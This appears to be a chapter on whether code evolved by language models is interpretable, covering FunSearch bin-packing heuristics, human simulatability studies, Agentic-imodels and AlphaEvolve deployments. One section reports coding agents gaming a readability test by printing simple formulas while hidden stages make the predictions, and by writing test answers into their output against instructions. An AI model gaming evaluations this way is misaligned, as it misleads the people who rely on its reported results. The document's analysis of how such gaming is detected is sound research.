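Zhang and colleagues say that bloat control makes the evolved code more interpretable, and their main evidence is its length. One of their own examples shows how little a line count can reveal. They print parts of two parent operators and the child that the language model made from them. Each has a formula that penalises complex candidates, in which "stage" runs from 0 at the start of the search to 1 at the end:

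| Program | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Parent 1 | (size + height) × (0.3 + 0.7 × stage) / 100 |
| Parent 2 | (size + height) / (30 + 70 × stage) |
| Child | (size + height) × (0.4 + 0.6 × stage) / (40 + 60 × stage) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the child's formula as an interpolation between its parents, but its penalty is always (size + height) / 100, whatever the stage of the search. The stage appears in two terms, 40 + 60 × stage and 0.4 + 0.6 × stage, and the first is exactly 100 times the second, so they cancel.

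Neither a line limit nor a test that deletes whole lines can catch this, because the padding is inside one line. Counting the elements of the program's tree would catch it, since the formula has 15 and its simplified form has five. Each unit of length encourages a different way of saving space. Zhang and colleagues chose lines over tokens because a line count depends less on the length of variable names. FunSearch counts characters, which favors a variable called `r` over one called `repayment_share`. A tree count ignores names and layout, but counts 0.99992 as no more complex than 3.

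Removing code that does nothing almost always makes a program easier to read, because the reader has less to check. Shortening the program further may only make it denser, like the one-line spam filter, or remove the names and intermediate results that explained it.

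## A case study: evolved bin-packing heuristics

Evolved code can be short and still hard to explain. Researchers have examined one such program, a four-line heuristic for bin packing, in unusual detail. Bin packing means fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal size as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one arrives. Loading the vans in the earlier example was an online problem, as is assigning incoming jobs to computers. As in that example, the heuristics here are priority functions that score the bins, and each item goes into the bin with the highest score.

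Program A, which used the first van with room, is a standard rule called First Fit, and program B, which used the fullest van with room, is called Best Fit. Herrmann and Pallez cite theoretical work from 1984 that partly explains why these rules do so well. If item sizes are spread evenly between zero and at most half a bin, both rules very probably waste only a constant amount of space, however many items arrive. Herrmann and Pallez found no such analysis for items with a minimum size above zero, one of the cases FunSearch was used on.

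### FunSearch's result

Romera-Paredes and colleagues started the search from Best Fit and ran it on two kinds of simulated data. In the first, item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and a bin holds 150. These settings match those of the OR-Library, a standard benchmark. In the second, a bin holds 100 and item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that averages about 40 here, chosen because many real scheduling problems have similar distributions. The table shows the number of extra bins as a percentage of a lower bound on what any method would need, even one that saw all the items in advance.

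| Test data | Items | First Fit | Best Fit | FunSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR-Library | 120 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR-Library | 1,000 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

The lead over Best Fit grew with the number of items, although the OR-Library heuristic was evolved on training sets of only 120 items each. Ten separate runs on Weibull data all produced a heuristic that beat Best Fit. Their average excess on 10,000 items was 0.44 percent, compared with 3.90 percent for Best Fit.

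Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", and they describe a strategy that several of its bin-packing programs share. These programs put an item in the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise pick a bin that will have more space left over. This avoids small gaps that nothing can fill. On the OR-Library data, for example, Best Fit may leave gaps of 18 or 19, which stay empty because the smallest item is 20.

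### Reading c12

Herrmann and Pallez, two computer scientists in France, checked the claim by trying to explain the programs. The best one for the OR-Library data, which they call c12, is a list of 11 if-then branches that depend only on the gap, the room that would be left in a bin after the item went in.

| Gap | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
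| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 (three branches) | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two open bins have 45 and 55 units of space left and an empty bin has 150. The item would leave gaps of 5, 15 and 110, and the scores are 2, 0.97 and 0.99. c12 and Best Fit both use the bin with 45 left.

Without the bin that has 45 left, c12 puts the item in the empty bin, which scores 0.99 against 0.97 for the bin with 55 left. Best Fit puts the item in the bin with 55 left and permanently wastes 15 units. c12 keeps that bin available for an item between 48 and 55, which would nearly fill it, or one between 20 and 33, which would leave a gap of at least 22.

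An empty bin always scores 0.99, because even the largest item leaves a gap of 50 in it. A bin with a gap between 8 and 21 can therefore never win. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the five branches for gaps from 8 to 20 are useless. Without them, the branch for gaps up to 21 would catch the same cases and no decision would change. These branches are still in the printed program, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed unused lines before publishing their code. A reader might wonder why a gap of 9 scores lower than a gap of 12, but the difference serves no purpose.

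The simplified rule uses Best Fit among the bins where the gap would be about 7 or less, and otherwise uses the first bin where it would be more than 21. Herrmann and Pallez tested this smoothed version on 1,000 simulated instances of 500 items each. It used exactly as many bins as c12 on 68.8 percent of them and never differed by more than one bin. Both used about 2 percent fewer bins than Best Fit, or roughly four bins out of 210.

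They trace the gain to two conditions. All or nearly all items must exceed some minimum size, so that a smaller gap is nearly always wasted. There must also be many items, because the strategy leaves bins partly empty for later items that may fit better. With fewer than 90 items, too few good fits arrive, and c12 did worse than Best Fit on average.

### Why c14 defeats reading

The best program for the Weibull data, c14, has only four lines. With s for the size of the item, b for the room in a bin and c for the room in the emptiest bin, the first line gives each bin the number

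(b − c)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³

This number falls as the room in a bin increases, except that it rises slightly when the bin is almost empty. The second line makes the number negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. If the program returned the scores after the second line, it would use a bin that the item fills exactly, or else open a new one. That would be very wasteful, so the program's success must come from the third line, which subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. The fourth line returns the scores.

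The table shows the scores for an item of size 40 when two open bins have 45 and 70 left, followed by an empty bin with 100. It includes both orders of the open bins.

| Room left, in list order | After the second line | After the third line | Bin used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45, 70, 100 | −76.9, −25.6, −6.4 | −76.9, 51.3, 19.2 | 70 |
| 70, 45, 100 | −25.6, −76.9, −6.4 | −25.6, −51.3, 70.5 | 100 (new) |

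The bins are the same in both rows, but in the second row c14 opens a new bin because the bin listed just before it is fairly full. There is no packing reason for the choice to depend on the preceding bin.

Herrmann and Pallez write that they could not interpret c14 from its code beyond this line, so they studied its behaviour. They ran it on 50,000 items and compared each choice with that of Worst Fit, a rule that uses the emptiest open bin with enough room. When both rules used an open bin, they usually picked the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when Worst Fit would have left a gap of less than about 20.

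This suggested a rule in which an item goes into a bin that it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it goes into the emptiest open bin if that would leave a gap of more than 20, and into a new bin if not. The rule only approximates c14. In the example, it picks the bin with 70 left in both rows. The threshold of 20 does not appear in the code, and Herrmann and Pallez say they would have needed the same kind of experiments to interpret a black box.

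They call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, and conclude that c14 is not interpretable. But they then answer a different question, whether someone reading the code could have predicted that c14 would beat Best Fit. Anyone with a calculator can work out where c14 will put an item when only a few bins are open, so it is simulatable on small cases. Its code doesn't provide a reason to expect good packings, though, which makes it nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's terms.

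### The same rule in other formulas

EoH evolved its own heuristic on the same Weibull training data. The score rose from 0.962 to 0.993 during the search, where 1 would mean matching the lower bound. With s and b as in c14's formula and g for the gap, the program computes

score = b / ((e^g + 0.7) × e^g) + (s / b) × √g + 0.3

and adds another 0.5 if g is more than three times s. Herrmann and Pallez find this less opaque than c14, because a bin's score doesn't depend on its neighbours, but still hard to explain.

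For an item of 40 in bins of 100, the exponential term is 23.5 when the gap is 0, 4.4 when it is 1, and almost zero when it is 3 or more. The square-root term is largest when b is twice s, so the program favours bins with room for exactly two such items. It prefers an open bin to an empty one only if the item would leave a gap of 0, 1, or at least 27. The upper threshold varies with item size. It is 13 for an item of 30, and items of 50 or more go into an open bin only when they fit almost exactly.

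Another of FunSearch's programs for the OR-Library data follows a similar rule. For each bin, it computes 1.56 × b − s − 4 × ln(b) + 0.16, replaces the result with 0.56 × s if it is greater than s, and then uses the bin with the lowest number. With an item of 40 and bins of 150, it uses an open bin if the gap would be at most 9 or at least 22. Neither threshold is visible in the formula. The program is short, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues call it simple, but c12's longer list of branches makes the strategy much easier to see.

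Herrmann and Pallez wrote the shared strategy as a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. In simplified form, one version is:

```python
def priority(item, room):
    gap = room - item
    if gap <= a:
        return capacity - room + 1
    if gap < b:
        return -2
    return 1
```

The rule uses Best Fit when the gap would be at most a, avoids gaps between a and b, and applies First Fit to the rest. Another version uses Worst Fit instead of First Fit. The table shows when each program would put an item of 40 in an open bin instead of a new one.

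| Program | Bin capacity | Gaps it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best Fit | any | all |
| c12 | 150 | 0 to 7, 22 or more |
| FunSearch's logarithm formula | 150 | 0 to 9, 22 or more |
| Two-number rule with First Fit (a = 5, b = 24) | 150 | 0 to 5, 24 or more |
| EoH | 100 | 0 or 1, 27 or more |
| Two-number rule with Worst Fit (a = 1, b = 21) | 100 | 0 or 1, 22 or more |
| c14 | 100 | depends on the order of the bins |

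These values of a and b worked best in their tests. On the uniform data, the two-number rule beat Best Fit by 2.71 percent on average and c12 by 0.71 percent. On the Weibull data, it beat Best Fit by 3.39 percent, c14 by 0.12 percent and EoH by 0.15 percent. Herrmann and Pallez don't mention tuning on separate instances, so the narrowest leads could be partly luck. But many nearby settings did about equally well, which makes a large error unlikely. The tuning took a few minutes on a laptop.

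Like the evolved programs, the rule does poorly when there are few items. In the worst case, it uses capacity / (capacity − b) times as many bins as needed, which is about 1.19 times for a capacity of 150 and b = 24.

### Which heuristics transfer

Both kinds of training data in the FunSearch paper are narrow. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five evolved heuristics and five hand-written ones on 6,064 instances from 12 data sets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Best Fit did best overall and had the lowest or joint lowest excess on ten of the 12.

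c12 came second overall. It did not win any data set outright but was close to Best Fit on most of them. Its code suggests a reason. The thresholds 7 and 21 are fixed numbers, and in nine of the data sets a bin holds at least 1,000 units. Gaps between 8 and 21 are then rare, so c12 almost always uses the first bin with enough room, which is First Fit. It probably transfers well because its special strategy switches off on unfamiliar data.

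c14 came last on every data set. Averaged over the data sets, it used 113 percent more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85 percent for Best Fit, and it won only one instance. EoH's heuristic never had the lowest excess on a data set, but it was never the worst either. A version that EoH's developers had evolved without the English descriptions came fourth and was the best of all on the one Weibull data set, even though Liu and colleagues had found it much worse than the full system.

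Liu and colleagues had also tested for transfer, but only by changing the number of items and raising the bin capacity from 100 to 500. With 1,000 items and a capacity of 500, EoH's excess was 2.13 percent, against 4.50 for Best Fit and 6.75 for c14. They called this excellent generalisation. The result shows that c14 does poorly even on instances close to its training data, but it did not indicate how EoH would do on the wider set of instances.

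Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the evolved heuristics by tuning their numbers with an ordinary program. This barely helped on the full benchmark, and it made c12 worse on the data c12 was made for. On the OR-Library sets with 1,000 items, c12's excess rose from 2.47 to 5.16 percent, which is worse than Best Fit. They tuned on only five instances, which was probably too few. The two-number rule was easier to tune, and Herrmann and Pallez used 100 instances to compare its settings.

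Herrmann and Pallez retuned their rule for several other uniform and Weibull distributions, and the best version beat all the evolved heuristics on each. The comparison isn't quite fair, because c12 and c14 kept their original numbers, and the short rule would also be specialised if its two numbers were fixed. The short rule's advantage is that a person can tell which two numbers to change and when the strategy will not work at all.

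### Whether the evolved code helped

Defenders of program search can reply that unreadable code still led experts to a simple rule. Herrmann and Pallez partly agree. They say their study seems to support the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues had in mind, in which the search suggests a solution and researchers examine it for useful features. They also concede that knowing that a better heuristic than Best Fit existed may have helped them find theirs. They call this informed exploration rather than genuine insight from the language model, because the patterns they found were not explicit in the code.

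That is true of c14, whose main contribution was to show that an excess far below Best Fit's was possible, but not of c12. c12's branches contain the numbers 7 and 21, and the two-number rule is a tidied version of c12 with adjustable thresholds. The summary that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published with the program also describes the main idea correctly.

Nobody has tested whether experts would have found the rule without the evolved programs. The reasoning is short once someone notices that no item is smaller than 20, and Herrmann and Pallez suspect that nobody had published it because the problem seemed unimportant. But the programs were public for almost two years before the two audited them. Of the 744 papers that had cited FunSearch by October 2025, 91 mentioned bin packing, and Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the heuristics themselves. Later groups mostly evolved new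 ones, as Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) did in *X-evolve*. They repeat the claim that such programs are inherently easier to understand, although their prompt tells the model to write no comments.

The FunSearch paper contains a better example of experts learning from code, in a problem from pure mathematics. The task was to build large collections of vectors, called admissible sets, with entries 0, 1 or 2. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that an evolved priority function for vectors of length 12 always treated certain groups of three positions alike. They checked that the collection it built had the same symmetry, and then limited the search to symmetric collections, of which there are far fewer. Before FunSearch, the best known lower bound on a related constant was 2.2180. The first program raised it to 2.2184 and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202, so most of the gain came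 after people had read the code.

They had also evolved that function further to make it easier to understand, using a score that subtracted a tiny penalty for each highly ranked vector that could not go into the collection. The resulting program was longer, but its pattern was easier to see. For bin packing, a similar penalty could count the decisions that change when the bins are reordered. c14 would score badly on it, and c12 much better.

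### How far the case generalises

One problem is enough to show that a four-line program can be harder to explain than a list of 11 branches, and that a simple rule can match a complicated evolved one, but not how often either happens. Two specialists judged the three programs in the audit, and they did not measure how well other readers understood them. Heuristics for bin packing with a minimum item size may also be unusually easy to simplify, because they depend so much on one fact about the data.

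The choice of programs matters too. c14 is the best scorer on the Weibull data, with an excess of 0.32 percent on 10,000 items, compared with an average of 0.44 percent for the ten runs. If one of the other runs produced a program as clear as c12, choosing it over c14 would probably have raised the excess by about a tenth of a percentage point.

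## Tests of whether a reader can predict what a program does

Herrmann and Pallez used expert judgement to assess c12 and c14. A simulatability test instead measures how often a reader can predict a program's result. The reader gets the program's text and a new case, and has to work out the result without running the code. The tester then runs the code and counts the correct answers.

A reader of the five-line spam filter might have to predict whether it blocks a stranger's message that mentions a prize and has no links. The message scores 2, so the filter lets it through. The reader might then have to predict what happens if the stranger adds a link, which raises the score to 3 and makes the message spam. A harder task is to work backwards from the output and find how many links a colleague's message without the word "prize" would need before the filter blocked it, which is six. *Evaluating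 Explainable AI* (2020) reports tests of this kind with people, and calls predicting the output "forward simulation" and predicting the effect of a change "counterfactual simulation".

### A language model as the reader

Testing people takes too long for a program search, which needs a score for every candidate. In Agentic-imodels, Singh and colleagues used a language model as the reader instead. The system evolves regressors, models that predict a number from a row of a table. It is meant to give AI agents, rather than people, interpretable tools for analysing data.

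A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, edits a single Python file that fits a model, predicts with it and prints it as text. After each edit, the agent runs an accuracy test and a reading test, logs both scores with a short description of the idea, and tries something else. Nine runs produced 467 working models. Singh and colleagues compared them with 16 existing ones: linear models, single trees, rule-based models, additive models (which sum a separate curve for each column) and four black boxes, including TabPFN.

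The accuracy test uses 65 tables, each cut to at most 1,000 rows and 50 columns. For each table, Singh and colleagues ranked all 483 models by error on held-out rows. They then averaged each model's ranks and divided by 483, so a rank of 0.16 means a model came about 77th on average.

The reading test fits a model to artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third column that has no effect. A fitted linear model might print y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. GPT-4o receives only this text and a question, such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other columns are 0. The answer is 2 × 2.98 + 0.01 = 5.97, and any answer close enough counts as correct. The score is the share of questions GPT-4o answers correctly.

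| Kind of question | Used in the search | Held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which columns matter | 6 | 26 |
| The prediction for a given case | 17 | 26 |
| The effect of changing an input | 6 | 26 |
| The input that gives a target output | 2 | 26 |
| The model's structure, such as its thresholds | 2 | 26 |
| Predictions for data from a complicated function | 10 | 27 |
| Total | 43 | 157 |

Singh and colleagues write that they split the 200 questions at random, but a random split was very unlikely to produce such even numbers in the last column. The different mix matters because some kinds of question are much harder than others. Across all the models, GPT-4o named the most important column correctly 97 percent of the time, but found the input that gives a target output only 25 percent of the time.

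Some of the failures are probably arithmetic mistakes by the reader. When 12 columns all contributed to the output, GPT-4o predicted it correctly 24 percent of the time, although a person with a calculator could add up 12 products. A language model also has advantages over a person, since it doesn't get tired of reading a long table of thresholds. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures what people would understand.

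### A hidden model behind the printed one

Among the existing models, the accurate ones were hard to simulate. TabPFN had a rank of 0.16, but GPT-4o correctly answered only 17 percent of the held-out questions about it. GPT-4o answered 69 percent correctly for ordinary linear regression, which had a much worse rank. Several evolved models seemed to avoid this trade-off. The table shows some of them, with the parts that their printed text omits.

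| Model | Rank (lower is better) | Held-out questions answered | Missing from the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 17% | The neural network |
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | An additive model that corrects the errors |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | A random forest that corrects the errors |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | Boosted trees |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 76% | Nothing described |
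| TinyDTDepth2, a tree with four leaves | 0.59 | 71% | Nothing described |
| Linear regression | 0.60 to 0.82 | 69% | Nothing |

HingeEBM first fits a function whose slope for each column can change at two points, then fits an additive model to the remaining errors. Its prediction is the sum of the two, but it prints only a simplified version of the first, with one slope per column.

Singh and colleagues print an example. The true function is 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ plus a term for x₂ that has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. HingeEBM prints

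y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

Suppose x₂ is −2 and the other columns are 0. The printed equation gives −3.19, while the true value is −0.6. The hidden stage is meant to bring the prediction closer to the true value, so a reader who does the arithmetic correctly will probably be wrong about the program's output by more than 2. The text is also headed "Ridge Regression", a different and simpler method.

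HingeEBM can still score well because the two tests use different data. Many of the reading questions come from artificial data with a simple formula, for which the equation is nearly exact and the hidden stage adds little. The accuracy score comes from real tables, where the hidden stage helps. The tests also check some answers against the formula that produced the data rather than against the model's predictions, so a text can pass by describing the data correctly even if the model behaves differently.

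Singh and colleagues describe two of the Codex models as using boosted trees to predict for a batch of rows and a short formula for a single row. If the code does switch in this way, it uses the printed formula for reading questions about one case and the stronger boosted trees for the accuracy test on a whole table.

The same trick appeared independently in several runs. Singh and colleagues present it as a design pattern, but it is a flaw for anyone who wants to predict the model's output. Among the table's models with nothing hidden, the best rank is 0.48, with 76 percent of questions answered. That is better than linear regression on both measures, but far from TabPFN's accuracy. Measuring the accuracy of the printed equation itself would remove the incentive to hide anything.

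A program such as the spam filter doesn't have this problem, because people read the same code that makes the predictions. The problem can arise when readers rely on a summary, such as the "thoughts" that EoH stores with its heuristics.

### Models that printed the answers

The prompt told the agents not to write the answers to the reading questions into their models, but some did, most often Codex at its highest reasoning setting. The text these models printed contained answers to the 43 questions used in the search. Singh and colleagues detected this because the models' scores dropped sharply on the 157 held-out questions. For the other models, scores on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.65, but leaving out the models whose scores dropped most is bound to raise that figure. Singh and colleagues suggest that future systems should keep the questions where the agent can't read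 them.

Held-out questions detect recited answers but not hidden stages, because a model with a hidden stage processes new questions the same way as old ones.

Changing the reader had a larger effect on some models than on others. When the text lacked the necessary information, GPT-5.4 tended to decline to answer, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed and happened to be right. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, HingeEBM fell to 50 percent and TabPFN to almost zero, while small decision trees gained. Across 41 models, the two readers' scores had a correlation of 0.83, so they mostly agreed on the order. (The paper contradicts itself on whether this check used the held-out questions.)

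Singh and colleagues also repeated the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 73 percent of the held-out questions about the best evolved model, compared with 69 percent for linear regression at the same accuracy rank, a difference of about six questions out of 157.

### Whether the printed models help other agents

Singh and colleagues tested the practical value of ten evolved models by giving them to four AI agents that analyse data. The agents worked on BLADE, a benchmark with 13 data sets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. GPT-4o compared the agents' analyses with the experts' and graded them from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

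The average grade rose from 4.4 to 7.5 for the weakest agent and from 8.1 to 8.7 for the strongest. Recommending existing interpretability packages in the same words changed the grades of three of the agents by at most 3.4 percent, so the improvement doesn't come just from telling an agent to use a package. Singh and colleagues report gains on all 13 data sets for every agent, but their detailed results show one small loss, from 7.9 to 7.7.

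On a set of mortgage applications, HingeEBM's coefficients helped the agents report a small effect of the applicant's gender. An equation that gives the rough size and direction of each effect may be enough to find such an effect, even if it doesn't reproduce the model's predictions. The grades are therefore better evidence that the printed text is a useful summary than that a reader can use it to predict the model's output.

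### What people can work out

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test of simulation by people that covers several kinds of model. Of the 1,000 people recruited online, the analysis included the 930 who said they had tried their best and passed a simple addition check. Each person worked out the yes-or-no output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three units in its hidden layer. They then had to say what the output would be after a small change to one input, without space to redo the calculation.

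Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they got a worksheet with a blank for every multiplication and sum. The inputs had names like a and b, so nobody could use outside knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original case | After the change | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77 | 77 | 64 |
| Logistic regression | 64 | 62 | 46 |
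| Neural network | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Most researchers would expect this order, but the scores are low. The models had only two to five inputs, yet more than a third of the participants got at least one of the two questions about the tree wrong. Participants did only modestly better than guessing on logistic regression, which many researchers regard as a standard interpretable model. Some participants may not have understood the worksheets, and programmers would probably do better.

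Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performs on a given case. In one tree, a path with five levels took 17 operations and a path with ten levels took 32. With more operations, participants took longer on every kind of model and were less accurate on trees. They consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. If we count only the obvious steps, the five-line spam filter takes about six operations, and the remainder filter takes about 1,200 for a 400-character email.

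Slack and colleagues summarise six studies by Lage and colleagues, each with 150 people, who had to simulate sets of rules, check their outputs and reason about changes. Longer and more complicated sets took more time but did not significantly affect accuracy. Kumar and colleagues, citing an earlier study, say that the size of CLIPPER's typical rule sets is well within the range that people can inspect. The results of Lage and colleagues are compatible with that, though they suggest that a longer set first increases the time readers need.

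Slack and colleagues describe work in which Lage and colleagues ran a search that chose decision trees partly by how users performed with them. The best proxy for human performance, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, varied with the data set. A search that penalises only length may therefore optimise the wrong measure for some tasks.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

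A person who can simulate a model may still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

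In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, seeing a model's coefficients helped people guess its predictions only when the model was small. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed best, and those who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, behind even those who saw none.

For ordinary apartments, participants followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although both models' predictions were more accurate on average than the participants' adjusted estimates.

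The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overestimated the price. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, and the result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload was the cause. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments removed almost all of the difference. In the third, people who estimated every price before seeing the model were also better at correcting the clear models.

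These results make it less certain that a doctor would spot a line that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma. The participants were laypeople paid a few dollars to judge single predictions, while a doctor reviewing a rule set would be looking for bad rules. But somebody who uses a transparent classifier for one case after another is more like the participants. A simple precaution is to have users make their own judgement before they see the program's output.

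### People reading evolved programs

Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, interviewed eight engineers and graduate students who used ShinkaEvolve's web interface to explore 50 programs from a program search. All eight could read code well, but they could not tell from the code and scores which strategy a program used. Two participants found the language model's short descriptions of each edit the most helpful. A co-author with six years of experience in competitive programming routinely copied evolved code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was.

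Liang and colleagues then built an interface that groups programs by strategy and has a language model explain the code line by line. Twelve people, three of whom had taken part in the interviews, used both interfaces for 25 minutes each. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding at 6.2 with the new interface and 4.7 with the old one. They rated the chat feature that explains code highest, at 6.4 on average.

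Those ratings measure how well people felt they understood. Nobody had to predict an evolved program's output, and an explanation can raise such ratings even if it is incorrect. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the generated explanations may be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors.

In a longer demonstration, the same co-author spent about 16 hours over seven days steering a search for a network-routing program. Among other useful discoveries, he noticed from the recorded running times that the best program used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. He asked for it to keep searching until just before the limit, which raised the score from about 44,000 to 44,500. He relied on the chat feature to follow the program's search logic.

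Mathematicians have had to do similar work without such an interface. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve found a much better program overnight, and its users then had to "decompile" it into something with human meaning.

Some researchers use a computed measure in place of human readers. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* measures simplicity by Halstead effort, a formula based on the numbers of operators and operands in the code, and interprets the simplest programs that fit the data well instead of the most accurate ones. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) has one language model describe a program in words and another rebuild it from the description, then scores the program by how closely the rebuilt version resembles the original. Scores were lower for obfuscated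 code, as they should be. But no person could apply the remainder filter to a long email, and it would probably still score well because a few sentences can specify its arithmetic exactly.

That paper, published in 2023, reported no systematic evaluation of whether such programs, which choose an agent's actions, are interpretable. It suggested cost as the reason, since the readers might have to be programmers. Liang and colleagues measured people's impressions, Herrmann and Pallez relied on their own expertise, and Singh and colleagues tested only language models. None of them measured how often people correctly predict what an evolved program will do.

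An experiment could compare how well readers predict the output of a program written in one attempt and one evolved for the same task. Each reader would get one of the two programs and several new cases, with a time limit. If the true difference were as large as the one Slack and colleagues found between trees (77 percent) and logistic regression (64 percent), it would take about 190 readers per program to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For bin-packing heuristics, readers could also predict which of two programs will use fewer bins.

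## Reports from systems in use

A few organisations use programs written by language models, and some give readability as a reason. The best documented of these programs helps run Google's data centres.

### Google's scheduling function

Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has to fit each job's processor and memory needs at once. If a machine runs out of processors while it still has free memory, no other job can use that memory, which engineers call stranded. Novikov and colleagues treated the task as online bin packing in which every item has two sizes. AlphaEvolve started from Borg's existing heuristic, and a simulator scored each candidate on historical records of Google's workloads.

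Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved function gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours machines with high scores. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. Here are the scores for a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory:

| Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
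| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |

The last machine scores worst because two such jobs would take all its processors and strand 48 GB of memory. Best Fit would choose the third machine, which the job fills exactly, but the evolved function scores the emptiest machine highest, as Worst Fit does. Novikov and colleagues print the code and a chart of its scores, which show how the function avoids stranding memory, but they don't explain why it favours empty machines. Borg also weighs other objectives, which may favour fuller machines.

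The published code calls c and m `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`. A residual is normally what is left over, so someone who trusted the names would conclude that the function favours machines the job nearly fills, when it does the opposite. The code would also divide by zero if a job requested no memory, so something outside the function has to prevent that.

Novikov and colleagues tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across Google's whole fleet. Measurements after the roll-out matched the simulator's results. On average, the function recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. They reported that by May 2025 it had been in production for more than a year.

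They had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. They say they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the rejected approach, so outsiders cannot check the claim that the code performed better. The claim about predictability is easier to check, because anyone can work out a machine's score on a calculator in eight operations. A mistake in the function would also do limited harm, because Borg first finds the machines that can run a job and the function only ranks those. A bad score can waste space but cannot send a job to a machine that is too small.

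Other parts of Borg depend on predictions that nobody can read off a formula. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a scoring method, also in use, that favours hosts whose virtual machines should all finish at about the same time. The scoring rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't show how the prediction model estimates the finishing times. In one example, the model expects a virtual machine to last 0.2 days at the start, 4 more days once it has run for a day, and 10 more after a week.

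Google also uses an AlphaEvolve heuristic in training its Gemini models, to decide how to cut large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit the chip. Novikov and colleagues ran the search on half of the input shapes they had collected from users and tested the heuristic on the other half. The operation ran 23 percent faster on average than with a heuristic designed by experts, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. The paper does not include the code. It gives the engineering time saved as several months, while the announcement gives it as weeks.

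### Compiler heuristics

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. It also decides when to inline a function, which means replacing a call to the function with a copy of its body. Inlining usually makes the program larger, but it can also let the compiler delete code that is no longer needed. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write inlining heuristics for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. In one variant, the language model wrote only the logic, with named settings, and an ordinary optimiser chose their values. This cut the share of invalid candidates from over 65 percent to 13 percent.

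The heuristic for making programs small has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's hand-written one. For one of Google's internal search applications, the search found a heuristic that made the program 5.23 percent smaller than LLVM's did. Its most aggressive rule inlines any function that has at most 150 instructions and only one use, since the compiler can then delete the original.

For most other functions, the heuristic compares the function's size with a threshold. The size is the sum of 3 for each call or branch, 2 for each operation such as a memory access, and 1 for each other operation. The threshold starts at 25 and rises by 10 for each constant argument and by 7 for each argument whose type matches the one the function expects. For example, if a call passes two arguments of the expected types to a function of size 45, the threshold is 25 + 7 + 7 = 39, so the compiler does not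 inline it. If one of those arguments is a constant, the threshold is 49 and the compiler inlines the call.

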